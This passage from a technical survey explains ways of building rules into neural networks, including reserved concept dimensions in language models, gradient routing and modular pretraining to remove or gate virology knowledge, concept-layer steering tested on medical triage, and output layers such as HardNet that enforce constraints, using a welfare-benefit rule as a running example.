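About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. With them excluded, accuracy in the interactive sparrow group was 86%, significantly higher than the 79% among people who saw only the answer. This is the main evidence that interaction adds something to ordinary AI advice, but it is weak because the result was barely significant ($p = 0.049$) and people who chose to interact may have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues doubt that carefulness explains the whole difference, since the same exclusion did not change the result for emails.

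They conclude that bottlenecks help most when the task is difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and people actively use the controls. People who changed concepts also rated the network lower on whether it could outperform a novice, perhaps because they noticed its mistakes. Both tasks had only two possible answers and six concepts, so the results may not carry over to networks with dozens of concepts to check.

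## Can features be reserved inside a large language model?

The bottleneck networks described so far mostly sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. A large language model writes text on any subject, so nobody can list all the concepts it needs. Some researchers therefore reserve a few places in the model's internal state for chosen concepts and leave the rest unrestricted. Others pass the whole state through a layer with tens of thousands of named concepts and add unnamed features to represent whatever the named ones don't cover.

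### The internal state of a language model

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, uses 3,072 numbers per token, and each position in the list is called a dimension. Every layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from other tokens, and the other part is a small network that works on each token separately. Researchers call the list the residual stream because all the layers add to it.

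After the last layer, the model gives every possible token $y$ a score

$$\ell_y = h^{\top} W_y$$

where $h$ is the final list and $W_y$ is a list of weights for that token. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear in the text.

In a large language model, as in other networks, a concept such as "the applicant is married" normally has no dimension of its own. To find a concept, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

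### Sixteen reserved dimensions

Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, chose in advance which dimensions of Phi-3-Mini should represent five concepts (dogs, cats, animals, food and programming). They assigned each concept between one and four dimensions, 16 in total. These dimensions should hold a fixed positive value when the model's text requires knowledge of the concept, and zero otherwise. For example, an answer about the world's most popular pet counts as "dogs" even if the word never appears.

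Other language models wrote 50,000 training texts, each about a random subset of the five concepts, so the right values were known. Ye and Cui then trained all of Phi-3-Mini's weights in two stages:

1. The training program writes the correct values into the reserved dimensions at every layer, and the model learns to use them.
2. The program stops supplying the values, and a position loss penalises the model if it does not produce them itself.

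The position loss is the average squared error over the 16 reserved dimensions and the model's $K$ layers:

$$\frac{1}{16 \times K}\ \sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{\text{reserved}} (a-t)^2$$

Here $a$ is the value the model produces in one reserved dimension at one layer, and $t$ is the target. If the model produces 3 in one "dogs" dimension whose target is 4, and the other 15 values are right, the average for that layer is $1/16$, or about 0.06. The program adds this loss to the ordinary text-prediction loss and gradually increases its weight.

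Ye and Cui tested whether the model used the reserved dimensions by overwriting them while it was writing. When asked for a funny story, the model wrote about an inventor and a parrot. With "animals" and "dogs" switched on, it wrote about a dog called Rover. With "animals" on and "dogs" off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. When asked for its favourite animal with "animals" off and "food" on, it wrote about cooking.

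Ye and Cui call this control near-total, but their evidence is six steered answers to two prompts. They don't report a success rate or how often the model sets the 16 values correctly without help.

They do measure whether the concepts moved into the reserved dimensions. The table gives the accuracy of probes on the original model, using all 3,072 dimensions, and on the trained model, using only the 3,056 unreserved ones. Finance is a control concept with no reserved dimensions.

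| Concept | Original model | Trained model, unreserved dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Average of the five | 82.3% | 71.9% |
| Finance | 87.0% | 85.4% |

The average fell by 10.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for finance, so some of the information left the other dimensions. But much of it stayed, and for programming the unreserved dimensions lost very little. If each concept was present in about half the texts, guessing would score 50%, and the unreserved dimensions kept, on average, about two thirds of their advantage over guessing.

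Ye and Cui explain the shift by arguing that a second copy of a concept wastes space, so training gradually removes it. The first training stage offers a more direct explanation for the steering. When the program sets "dogs" before a story begins, the model can use that hint about the topic to predict the next tokens more easily, so relying on the reserved dimensions already lowers the ordinary loss. A version trained without the first stage would help separate the two explanations, but Ye and Cui do not report one.

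Reserving dimensions made the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text, as measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 11 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 11 equally likely tokens. Reserving 16 dimensions raised perplexity from 11.04 to 11.16. Reserving 64 raised it to 12.04, and reserving 128, about 4% of the dimensions, raised it to 12.22.

For a rule like the welfare benefit's, the larger problem is that the dimensions only indicate that a text involves a topic. A letter that says "I am not married" involves marriage as much as one that says "I am married", so a developer would have to label the training texts by whether each criterion holds. Nobody has shown that the method works for conditions such as "has paid four of the last five contributions".

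### Choosing where a model learns

Gradient routing assigns a place to a concept without specifying any values. In ordinary training, the program works backwards from the loss to find how each internal feature affected it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply these signals by a mask that depends on the training example:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

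Here $v$ is a feature, the sum covers the later features $u$ calculated directly from it, and the tilde marks the modified signals. If $\alpha_{vu}=1$, training proceeds as usual, and if $\alpha_{vu}=0$, no signal passes back along that connection. The masks do not affect how the model calculates its output.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 303 million weights from scratch. Whenever the next token was "California", they blocked the signals to every dimension except the first in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" as well as "California", although only "California" had triggered the blocking. Adding a single number to that dimension made the model write about California.

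Cloud and colleagues call this spread absorption. They propose that the routed examples create a useful feature, which the model then also uses for related text, making it less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere. Absorption makes the method useful when labels are incomplete. They tried to remove knowledge of forests and trees from a small model trained on children's stories. When only some of the relevant stories had labels, routing those stories to extra neurons and then deleting the neurons removed more knowledge than leaving the labelled stories out of the training data. However, the model also got worse at other stories.

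A larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, showed that deletion can damage more than the targeted knowledge. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to a small group of neurons. Deleting the group raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair it, and on two of the biology texts to see whether the knowledge would return. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

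Later versions do less damage. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that blocks updates to the weights themselves and switches off the reserved part whenever the model trains on text known to be ordinary. It was used to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The resulting model did worse on biology than models of the same general ability trained without the biology articles. The method slowed learning of everything else by 6%. Restoring the lost biology took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after using a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

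Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module to every layer for each restricted subject. The output of a layer's modules is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the large core module, which is always on, and each other $m_i$ is 1 or 0. When the model trains on virology, the virology module always learns, but the shared weights learn only some of the time. When it trains on ordinary text, the program sometimes switches on a random module so that the model works well with or without it. An operator can later give one customer the version with the virology module and another the version without it.

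The researchers compared this with training a separate model for each set of permitted subjects. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. In a test on children's stories, the modular model scored 0.95 on topics whose module was on. With the deadlines module off, it scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, compared with 0.65 for a separate model that had never seen those stories. The two approaches gave similar results for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, but the modular approach needed one training run instead of five. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

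These methods suit rules that put a whole subject off limits, though a score of 0.61 is still far from that of a model with no knowledge of the subject. They are less suitable for rules with criteria. The benefit office needs a model that takes age into account and applies the right threshold. Routing texts about age to one module would not teach the model that the limit for women is 60.

A related idea is to pull one concept towards a chosen point in the internal state. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* tests this on a tiny network that compresses colours into four numbers and reconstructs them. An extra loss pulled red towards a fixed position, although pure red was labelled "red" only half the time. Red settled at the intended position, and the other bright colours formed a colour wheel in a circle with it. The circle was due in large part to other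 penalties, which pushed bright colours into a plane, gave every colour the same distance from the centre and kept different colours apart. The experiment shows that noisy labels can be enough to place a concept, but it did not test control over the output, and colours have a much simpler structure than language.

### Steerling-8B: a concept layer before the output

Guide Labs, an AI company, built named concepts into a language model from the start of its training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the result, Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. Most language models predict one token after another, whereas this one learns to fill in hidden tokens and can fill in several at once. Between its last layer and its output is a concept layer that splits the internal state into parts:

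$$h = \sum_c w_c\,e_c + u + r$$

Each known concept $c$ has a direction $e_c$ and a strength $w_c$ between 0 and 1. The term $u$ contains unknown concepts, which the model forms without labels, and the residual $r$ is whatever remains. Since the score of a token is $h^{\top}W_y$, it splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c w_c\,e_c^{\top}W_y + u^{\top}W_y + r^{\top}W_y$$

If "marriage" has a strength of 0.5 and $e_c^{\top}W_y$ is 2 for the token "spouse", the concept adds exactly 1 to that token's score, and setting its strength to zero removes that 1. We can calculate this effect exactly because the concept is part of the model's calculation, which isn't possible with a probe.

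Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the exact sum would still hold if the residual made up nearly all of it, so they also train the model to keep the residual small. They also acknowledge that the exact sum does not rule out leakage.

The unknown concepts and the residual also work like the residual channels described earlier, so switching off "marriage" may not stop the model from using information about marriage.

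#### Where the concepts came from

No existing list of concepts was broad enough, so the company made its own in three steps:

1. A language model tagged 44 million short passages from web pages, academic papers, code and other sources, which gave about 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged duplicates. A language model named the groups that remained.
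3. A smaller network learned to assign the resulting concepts to new passages, and labelled the training data of about 1.5 trillion tokens.

The final library has 33,732 entries. About 38% concern science, 15% technology, 15% the social sciences and 8% medicine. To check that the concepts mean something to people, the researchers showed nine annotators the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. The annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and that they were incoherent in 17%.

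Like Ye and Cui's labels, these record only what subject a passage concerns, not whether a statement about that subject is true. To enforce the benefit rule, a developer would need concepts such as "has capital of no more than £3,000" and training passages labelled accordingly.

#### The cost of the concept layer

Madsen and colleagues measured the layer's effect on efficiency by training many smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer caused a small loss of efficiency that did not grow with model size. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. In Steerling-8B, the layer accounts for 4% of the weights.

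On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B's average score was within about 10% of the averages for other open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison cannot show how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the models also differ in data and design. The series of smaller models is better evidence, though it provides little evidence about models much larger than 8 billion weights.

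### Parity bottlenecks: features without chosen meanings

Steerling-8B has one concept layer, near the output, so the layers before it remain as hard to interpret as in any other model. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, put a bottleneck in every layer instead. Just before the part of the layer that processes each token separately, the model approximates its internal state by combining a few directions from a very large fixed list. That part receives only the approximation.

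Storing so many directions for every layer would take too much memory, so the model calculates each one from its number in the list. The entries of a direction all have the same size and differ only in sign. For each entry, the model writes the direction's number in binary and counts the ones at the positions chosen for that entry. The sign is plus if the count is even and minus if it is odd. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary. An entry that uses the first and last digits is positive because there are two ones, while an entry that uses the first, second and last digits is negative because there are three. With well-chosen positions, any two directions are almost at right angles, so features interfere little with each other.

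Mack and colleagues estimate that training with this method takes 8 to 14 times as much computing time as ordinary training. A model with 1.3 billion weights needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same loss as an ordinary model trained on 3 billion, and each token took longer to process.

In return, the reserved features are easier to control. On three small language tasks, changing the model's answer took fewer edits than with sparse autoencoders, which break down a trained model's internal state into many features. But the reserved features scored 0.80 on an automated test of how well short descriptions capture their meaning, lower than the 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

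The main drawback for a user with a rule is that nobody chooses what the features mean. A developer could search a trained model for a feature that tracks marriage, but the design does not guarantee that one exists. Attention also bypasses the bottleneck and can use information that the chosen features omit.

### Correcting mistakes in medical triage

If named concepts take part in a model's calculation, changing them should correct its mistakes. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues tested this in March 2026 on an early release of Steerling-8B. The model had to identify which of 400 short patient messages and case descriptions contained a hazard that required action. Doctors had judged that 144 did.

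The researchers looked for concepts whose strength differed most between hazards the model had detected and similar ones it had missed. For each case they changed the top 20, trying five strengths from 0 to 1. They also tried values taken from the detected cases, and changed random concepts for comparison. The table covers the 132 hazards in cases written by a doctor. The model had originally missed 85 of them and detected 47.

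| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Hazards detected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 39 |
| Hazard concepts set near the top of their range in detected cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | 42 |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | 44 |

Every change did more harm than good, and the hazard concepts worked no better than random ones. Zero was the best of the five fixed strengths, which is odd because switching off hazard concepts should not help a model notice hazards.

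One possible explanation is chance. The model chose randomly between likely tokens when producing its original answers, and Basu and colleagues mention removing this randomness only for some of their experiments on another model. If any small change made the model answer afresh, with a one-in-three chance of reporting each hazard, we would expect about 28 corrections and 31 losses, close to the 26 and 29 for random concepts. Repeating the unsteered test with different random choices would show how many answers change without steering, but Basu and colleagues do not report doing this.

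#### What the model could do to begin with

Steerling-8B reported a hazard in 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones, so its answers barely depended on the patient's condition. Steering can help a model use what it has learned, but this model may have learned little that was useful for the task. The study cites Guide Labs' announcement of the base model. If it used that version, that may partly explain the poor results, since a base model normally has not yet learned to follow instructions. A larger or better-trained model might respond differently to the same method.

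#### Which concepts the researchers changed

Basu and colleagues describe the library as 33,732 medical concepts, but Guide Labs gives the same number for its general library, of which 8%, or about 2,700 concepts, are medical. The 20 concepts for each case were chosen by statistical comparison, not by a doctor. Their average strength was 0.053 in detected hazards and 0.051 in missed ones, a difference so small that the concepts may have had little to do with why the model missed a hazard.

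The researchers also observe that 99.92% of all concept strengths were below 0.01, and conclude that the concepts contribute very little to the model's output. But low strengths alone do not show this, because a short message concerns only a few subjects, and the remaining 0.08% still amounts to about 27 active concepts per case. A more direct test would measure how much of each token's score comes from the known concepts, the unknown ones and the residual.

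#### How the answers were scored

A program counted an answer as detecting a hazard if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". The program missed equivalent advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, the measured detection rate rose from 35% to 43% for Steerling-8B and from 45% to 73% for Qwen 2.5 7B, the other model in the study.

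Basu and colleagues argue that this does not bias their comparison, because they scored steered and unsteered answers in the same way. But it adds noise. If steering changed "call your doctor" to "contact the provider", the program would record a lost detection even though the advice was the same.

#### Evidence from the second model

The "near-perfect internal representations" in the study's title are Qwen's, not Steerling-8B's. A probe on Qwen's internal state ranked a random hazard above a random harmless case 98.2% of the time. The researchers infer that Qwen detects far more hazards internally than its output shows. Their best method of steering Qwen, which adds a chosen direction to its internal state, corrected 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed but made it miss 4 of the 65 it had detected.

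The probe may have relied partly on whether a case was invented or real. Doctors had invented 92% of the hazardous cases but only 27% of the harmless ones, and the rest were real messages from patients' records. A classifier that recognised only the source of a text would rank a hazardous case above a harmless one about 83% of the time. Basu and colleagues suggest that such a probe could alert staff to cases the model is likely to get wrong. Before relying on it, a hospital would need to test it on hazardous and harmless messages from the same source.

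## Can a network be built so that it cannot break the rule?

With most of the methods described so far, a network can still break the rule on some inputs. A final layer can prevent this by checking each output and changing any that is not allowed. Konstantinov and Utkin's woodpecker layer does this by giving forbidden combinations a probability of zero. Other layers can enforce numerical limits, choices between alternatives and long lists of logical requirements.

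### Correcting an output by formula

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, consider rules that limit weighted sums of a network's outputs. If $f$ is the list of outputs for some input, the rule is

$$b_l \le A f \le b_u$$

Each row of the table $A$ contains the weights of one sum, and $b_l$ and $b_u$ list the sums' lower and upper limits. If a sum has no lower limit, its entry in $b_l$ is minus infinity. If a sum must equal a fixed value, its two limits are the same. The weights and limits may depend on the input. In the benefit example, the upper limit on the eligibility score could be 0 if the stated capital exceeds £3,000, and 1 otherwise.

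The final layer replaces $f$ with

$$P(f) = f + A^{+}\bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}(b_l - Af) - \mathrm{ReLU}(Af - b_u)\bigr]$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the first term in the brackets is the amount by which each sum falls below its lower limit, and the second is the amount by which it exceeds its upper limit. If the output obeys the rule, both terms are zero and the output stays the same. The table $A^{+} = A^{T}(AA^{T})^{-1}$, called the pseudoinverse of $A$, converts the required change in the sums into a change in the outputs.

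Suppose a network outputs 0.8 and 0.6, and their sum must not exceed 1. Then $A$ is the single row $(1\ \ 1)$, $Af$ is 1.4 and the excess is 0.4. Since $AA^{T} = 2$, both entries of $A^{+}$ are ½. The layer subtracts 0.2 from each output, which gives 0.6 and 0.4.

The formula works only if at least one output satisfies all the limits and $A$ has full row rank. Full row rank means that no row is a weighted sum of the other rows, so there can be no more rows than outputs. Under these conditions, Min and Azizan prove that the formula moves every sum that breaks a limit exactly to that limit and leaves the other sums unchanged.

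Keeping the other sums fixed can make the correction larger than necessary. If the first output in the example also had an upper limit of 0.9, its value of 0.8 would be allowed and the layer would preserve it. The result would be 0.8 and 0.2, although 0.6 and 0.4 also satisfy both limits and are closer to the original outputs.

The rank condition excludes some common rules. If two outputs must not be negative and their sum must not exceed 1, $A$ needs three rows for only two outputs. Enforcing only the limit on the sum would change outputs of 1.2 and 0 to 1.1 and −0.1.

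### Does the layer limit what a network can learn?

A network that follows the rule is of little use if it is inaccurate, so it matters whether the layer restricts what the network can learn. A large enough ordinary network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. Min and Azizan prove that networks with their layer can do the same for any continuous function that satisfies the limits, as long as the weights in $A$ vary continuously with the input.

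The proof relies on the fact that the correction is small whenever the uncorrected output is close to a target that obeys the rule. Suppose the target's two values add up to at most 1, and each of the network's outputs is within 0.01 of its target. The outputs then add up to at most 1.02, so the layer moves each one by at most 0.01 and leaves it within 0.02 of its target. The theorem shows that an accurate network with the layer exists, but not that training will find it.

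In one experiment, networks learned a curve from 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, while the limits applied from −2 to 2. The average squared error was 0.16 for a network with the layer, 1.85 for an ordinary network and 2.36 for one trained with a penalty for violations. The layer probably helped most outside the range of the training points, where it still enforced the limits.

In another experiment, networks had to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. The network with the layer satisfied every constraint and came within about 1.3% of a conventional solver's result. It took 7 milliseconds, while the solver took 1,182. The network trained with a penalty took 0.4 milliseconds, but its answers satisfied none of the 50 equations exactly.

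### Either-or rules

HardNet's limits must all hold at once, so they cannot express a rule such as "the output must be at least 2 or at most −2". Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2022), in *MultiplexNet*, handle such rules by giving the output layer one branch for each alternative. If $\tilde{x}$ is the unrestricted output and $g$ is a smooth function that is never negative, the two branches are

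$$h_1 = g(\tilde{x}) + 2, \qquad h_2 = -g(-\tilde{x}) - 2$$

With $g(z) = \log(1+e^z)$, an unrestricted output of 0.5 becomes about 2.97 in one branch and −2.47 in the other. Both values obey the rule, so the network can select either branch without breaking it. The training loss is the average of the branches' losses, weighted by the probability the network gives each branch.

Hoernle and colleagues tested this on photographs from 100 classes that form 20 groups, such as trees. The rule required the network to be confident about the group, even if it was unsure of the exact class. The table compares MultiplexNet with an ordinary network, a network trained with a DL2 penalty, and a network designed by hand to predict the group first and then the class.

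| Network | Correct class | Correct group | Obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.0% | 84.0% | 83.8% |
| DL2 penalty | 75.3% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| Designed by hand | 71.2% | 84.7% | 100% |
| MultiplexNet | 74.4% | 85.4% | 100% |

MultiplexNet always obeyed the rule and lost little accuracy on the exact class. But the rule only requires the network to be confident in some group, even if that group is wrong, and the network still chose the wrong group for 14.6% of the images.

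The method requires the rule to be written as alternatives joined by "or", which can make it very long. Ten requirements that each offer two choices can produce 1,024 alternatives, and each alternative needs a branch.

### Logical requirements and road scenes

Many requirements concern labels rather than quantities. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that builds a correcting layer from a text file of requirements. These can be logical statements, such as "a traffic light is never both red and green", or linear inequalities, such as "a patient's maximum haemoglobin is at least as high as the minimum".

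*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes CCN+, the method behind the logical layer. The developer puts the outputs in order, and a program turns each requirement into an if-then rule, with the requirement's last output in the conclusion. The layer then goes through the outputs in that order and adjusts each one to satisfy the rules that have it in their conclusion.

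The chosen order can change the answer. Suppose every shark must also be a fish, and scores above 0.5 count as yes. A network gives a picture a score of 0.8 for "shark" and 0.3 for "fish". If "fish" comes last, the rule is "if shark, then fish", and the layer can raise "fish" to 0.8. If "shark" comes last, the rule becomes "if not fish, then not shark", and the layer can lower "shark" to 0.3. The picture is therefore labeled as both a shark and a fish in the first case, and as neither in the second. Both answers obey the requirement, so it provides no basis for choosing between them.

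To test such methods on real data, *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) adds 243 logical requirements to 22 videos of road scenes. Labels from a set of 41 describe what each object is, what it is doing and where it is. Most of the requirements forbid giving the same object a particular pair of labels. Others list possibilities, such as "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". *ROAD-R* includes only requirements that all the human labels satisfy, so it leaves out "pedestrians should cross at crossings".

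Only about one in 440,000 combinations of the 41 labels satisfies all the requirements. Six detectors trained in the ordinary way assigned a label when its score passed a threshold. At every threshold, more than 90% of their predictions broke at least one requirement, and at a strict threshold of 0.9, about 99% did. One likely reason is that a strict threshold leaves out required labels, since every object needs at least one label for its type and, unless it is a traffic light, one for its location. More accurate detectors did not always follow the requirements better.

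Giunchiglia and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss and a layer that corrects the output. Every prediction of the resulting detectors satisfied all 243 requirements. The best detector's accuracy score also rose from 30.8 to 31.8 out of 100, and from 16.0 to 17.3 under a stricter standard for locating objects. These gains reflect the combined effect of the penalty and the correction. Stoian and colleagues report that training with the correcting layer raised the score from 28.8 to 30.3 on the same dataset. They also found small gains in predicting gene functions and in generating realistic tables of data.

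### Any number of linear limits

In 2026, three groups of researchers extended HardNet to rules it could not handle. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, removed the rank condition, so a developer can set any number of linear limits. The layer leaves an output unchanged if it obeys all of them. Otherwise it does the following:

1. List every combination of limits that contains no more limits than there are outputs.
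2. For each combination, calculate a candidate that lies exactly on those limits.
3. Discard every candidate that breaks another limit.
4. Return the remaining candidate closest to the original output.

For a combination $\gamma$ with weights $A_\gamma$ and limits $b_\gamma$, the candidate is

$$f - A_\gamma^{+}(A_\gamma f - b_\gamma) + (I - A_\gamma^{+}A_\gamma)\,w$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first two terms move the output onto the chosen limits. The list $w$ comes from a second trained network and slides the candidate along those limits, so training can find a better position than the nearest one.

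With outputs of 1.2 and 0 again, and $w$ at zero, there are three limits and six combinations of them. The limit on the sum alone gives 1.1 and −0.1, which the layer discards because one output is negative. Combining the limit on the sum with the limit on the second output gives 1 and 0, the closest candidate that obeys all three limits.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the final output always satisfies every limit, as long as some output can. They also prove that, with the layer, the network can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the limits. The drawback is the number of combinations, which reaches 616,665 for 20 limits on ten outputs.

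In a test with five outputs, five inequalities and three equations, CAffNet satisfied every constraint and came close to a conventional solver's result. It took 1.3 seconds for 1,000 problems, compared with 25.7 seconds for the solver and 0.002 seconds for HardNet. A version of CAffNet that considers fewer combinations took 0.7 seconds. HardNet violated almost all the equations, but the problem had too many constraints for HardNet's guarantee to apply.

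### Nonlinear limits

Some rules are not linear, such as the requirement that a robot stay outside an oval obstacle. No general formula can correct such an output in one step. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, therefore correct it gradually, using

$$y_{k+1} = y_k - J^{T}(JJ^{T} + \varepsilon I)^{-1}\, r(y_k)$$

Here $y_k$ is the output after $k$ steps and $r$ lists the remaining violations. The table $J$ gives the rate at which each restricted quantity changes with each output, and the positive number $\varepsilon$ keeps the steps small.

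Suppose the square of a single output may not exceed 1, the network outputs 2, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. The violation is $4 - 1 = 3$ and $J$ is 4, so the first step subtracts $12/16.3$ and gives 1.264. The next two steps give 1.038 and 1.003. The output keeps getting closer to 1 but always remains slightly above it.

The guarantee is therefore weaker than HardNet's. Goertzen and colleagues prove that enough steps make the violation as small as the user likes, provided that the restricted quantities and the slope of the total violation do not change too abruptly, the slope does not vanish while a violation remains, and $\varepsilon$ is large enough.

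In an experiment, a network planned ten steps of a robot's movement around an obstacle, with 50 outputs and 80 constraints. The layer made 500 corrections to each plan. Over 100 starting positions, the quantity being minimized was on average 1.4% higher than with a conventional solver, compared with 25% higher for a network trained with a penalty. The largest violation was 0.006 for the obstacle and 0.058 for the equations of motion.

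The theorem does not explain these good results, because the experiment's $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 appears too small for it to apply. The theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to exceed half of a number that measures how abruptly the slope changes. The equations of motion alone make that number at least 2, because each links two successive positions, so $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed 1.

### Several separate regions

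A vehicle that may pass an obstacle on the left or the right has two separate regions of allowed positions. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) trains an additional network to estimate how far an output is from each allowed region. If the output is outside all of them, the layer moves it to the nearest point of the region with the smallest estimated distance.

Poor estimates may send the output to a more distant region, but the guarantee still holds because that region is also allowed. MultiplexNet offers a similar guarantee by learning which branch to use, whereas ShardNet measures distances and is designed for regions whose shape changes with the input.

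The main test used an object that a controller pushes back and forth along a line. The network had to imitate a given controller without letting the object leave two allowed regions. An ordinary network imitated it almost perfectly but often broke the rule, so the given controller evidently broke it too. Chung and Kousik compared ShardNet with an earlier method that repairs a network's weights until the network complies. Both networks obeyed the rule, but ShardNet's imitation error was 0.3 and the repaired network's was 0.8.

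ShardNet is slow because it solves an optimisation problem for each correction, and Chung and Kousik have tested it only on problems with few dimensions.

### Correction during or after training

A developer can also attach a correcting layer to a network that is already trained. This gives the same guarantee, and it is the only option for a company that cannot retrain the model it uses. However, the network has not learned to produce outputs that are still good after correction.

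In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. A network trained with CAffNet's layer brought the robot close to the goal without any violation. When they trained a network without the layer and added it afterwards, the robot got stuck near an obstacle, even though every command it received was allowed.

Min and Azizan found a similar result in a similar steering task. They took a standard controller designed without regard to obstacles and changed each command just enough to make it safe. They scored performance by combining distance from the goal with control effort, so lower scores are better. The adjusted controller scored 948, and a network trained with HardNet's layer scored 519, both without violations. An unconstrained network scored 422 by breaking the safety limits.

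Training with the layer may keep the network from learning the rule itself, a disadvantage these tests do not measure. Suppose the layer sets the benefit score to 0 whenever capital exceeds £3,000. For an applicant above that limit, small changes to the network's weights usually make no difference to the corrected score, so the network learns nothing from that case and may never learn the limit. If someone later removed the layer, the network might approve people with any amount of capital.

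### Override rules

The simplest correction is ordinary code that replaces some of the network's outputs. *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) defines an override rule by a condition on the input, a condition on the network's output, and an action. If both conditions hold, the system takes that action regardless of what the network chose.

Katz's main example is DeepRM, a system that assigns a computer's processors and memory to waiting jobs. Its network sometimes selected a job that did not exist. The developers added a rule that changes this choice to "pass", which means waiting until other jobs finish.

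For a rule that fixes the answer, such as refusing everyone with capital above £3,000, an override gives the same guarantee as a correcting layer and is easier to understand. It is less suitable when many answers are allowed. If two outputs must add up to at most 1 but add up to 1.4, an override has to replace them with fixed values, whereas HardNet's correction keeps the difference between the original outputs.

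Overrides also become hard to manage as their number grows, because two of them may require different actions for the same input. Katz proposes writing each override as a separate module that can block some of the network's choices. The system then takes the highest-scoring choice that no module blocks. This gives a fixed way to combine the rules, but the system stops if they block every choice.

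### Proving that a finished network complies

Formal verification tries to prove that a finished network obeys a rule throughout a region of inputs. The leading programs rely on bounds on each layer's outputs, which can be too loose. For example, suppose a tiny network outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, where $x$ lies between 0 and 2. The output never exceeds 1. But the first term can be as high as 2 and the second as low as 0, so bounding them separately shows only that the output is at most 2.

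An exact method splits the problem into cases according to which units are on, meaning their ReLU receives a positive number, and which are off. In each case, the network is just a weighted sum. For $x$ between 1 and 2, both units are on and the output is $x - (x-1) = 1$. For $x$ between 0 and 1, only the first is on and the output is $x$. So the output is at most 1 in both cases. Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so 64 units could require about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, but practical programs can rule out most of these without checking them one by one.

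Min and Azizan write that exact methods have not scaled to practical networks, while approximate ones are often inconclusive. The network that Chung and Kousik verified gives an idea of the size that was manageable in 2026. It has one hidden layer of 64 units and judges whether an action keeps the moving object safe. Its only inputs are the object's position and speed and the proposed push. Checking the whole rule exactly was still too difficult, so they approximated part of it. They warn that the techniques "scale poorly with dimensions". Programs in the 2026 competition checked much larger image classifiers, but only near particular pictures.

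When verification fails, it may produce an input on which the network breaks the rule, but it does not repair the network. Chung and Kousik retrained their network on such inputs until it passed, which took 113 rounds. Retraining may never end, because correcting one violation can create another. A correcting layer avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for any network weights.

Verification remains useful for rules that compare different inputs, such as the rule that an applicant's score must not fall with age. A layer that processes one applicant at a time cannot enforce this rule, because the limit on each score depends on the scores the network would give the same applicant at other ages.

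### What the guarantee leaves out

A correcting layer can enforce a rule only if the rule is expressed in quantities that the layer receives. Hoernle and colleagues give the example of an image classifier and the rule that dogs have four legs. It is unclear how to state this rule in terms of pixels, and a dog's legs may not be visible in the image. Similarly, a layer in the benefit office can compare an applicant's stated capital with £3,000, but it cannot check whether the applicant has told the truth.

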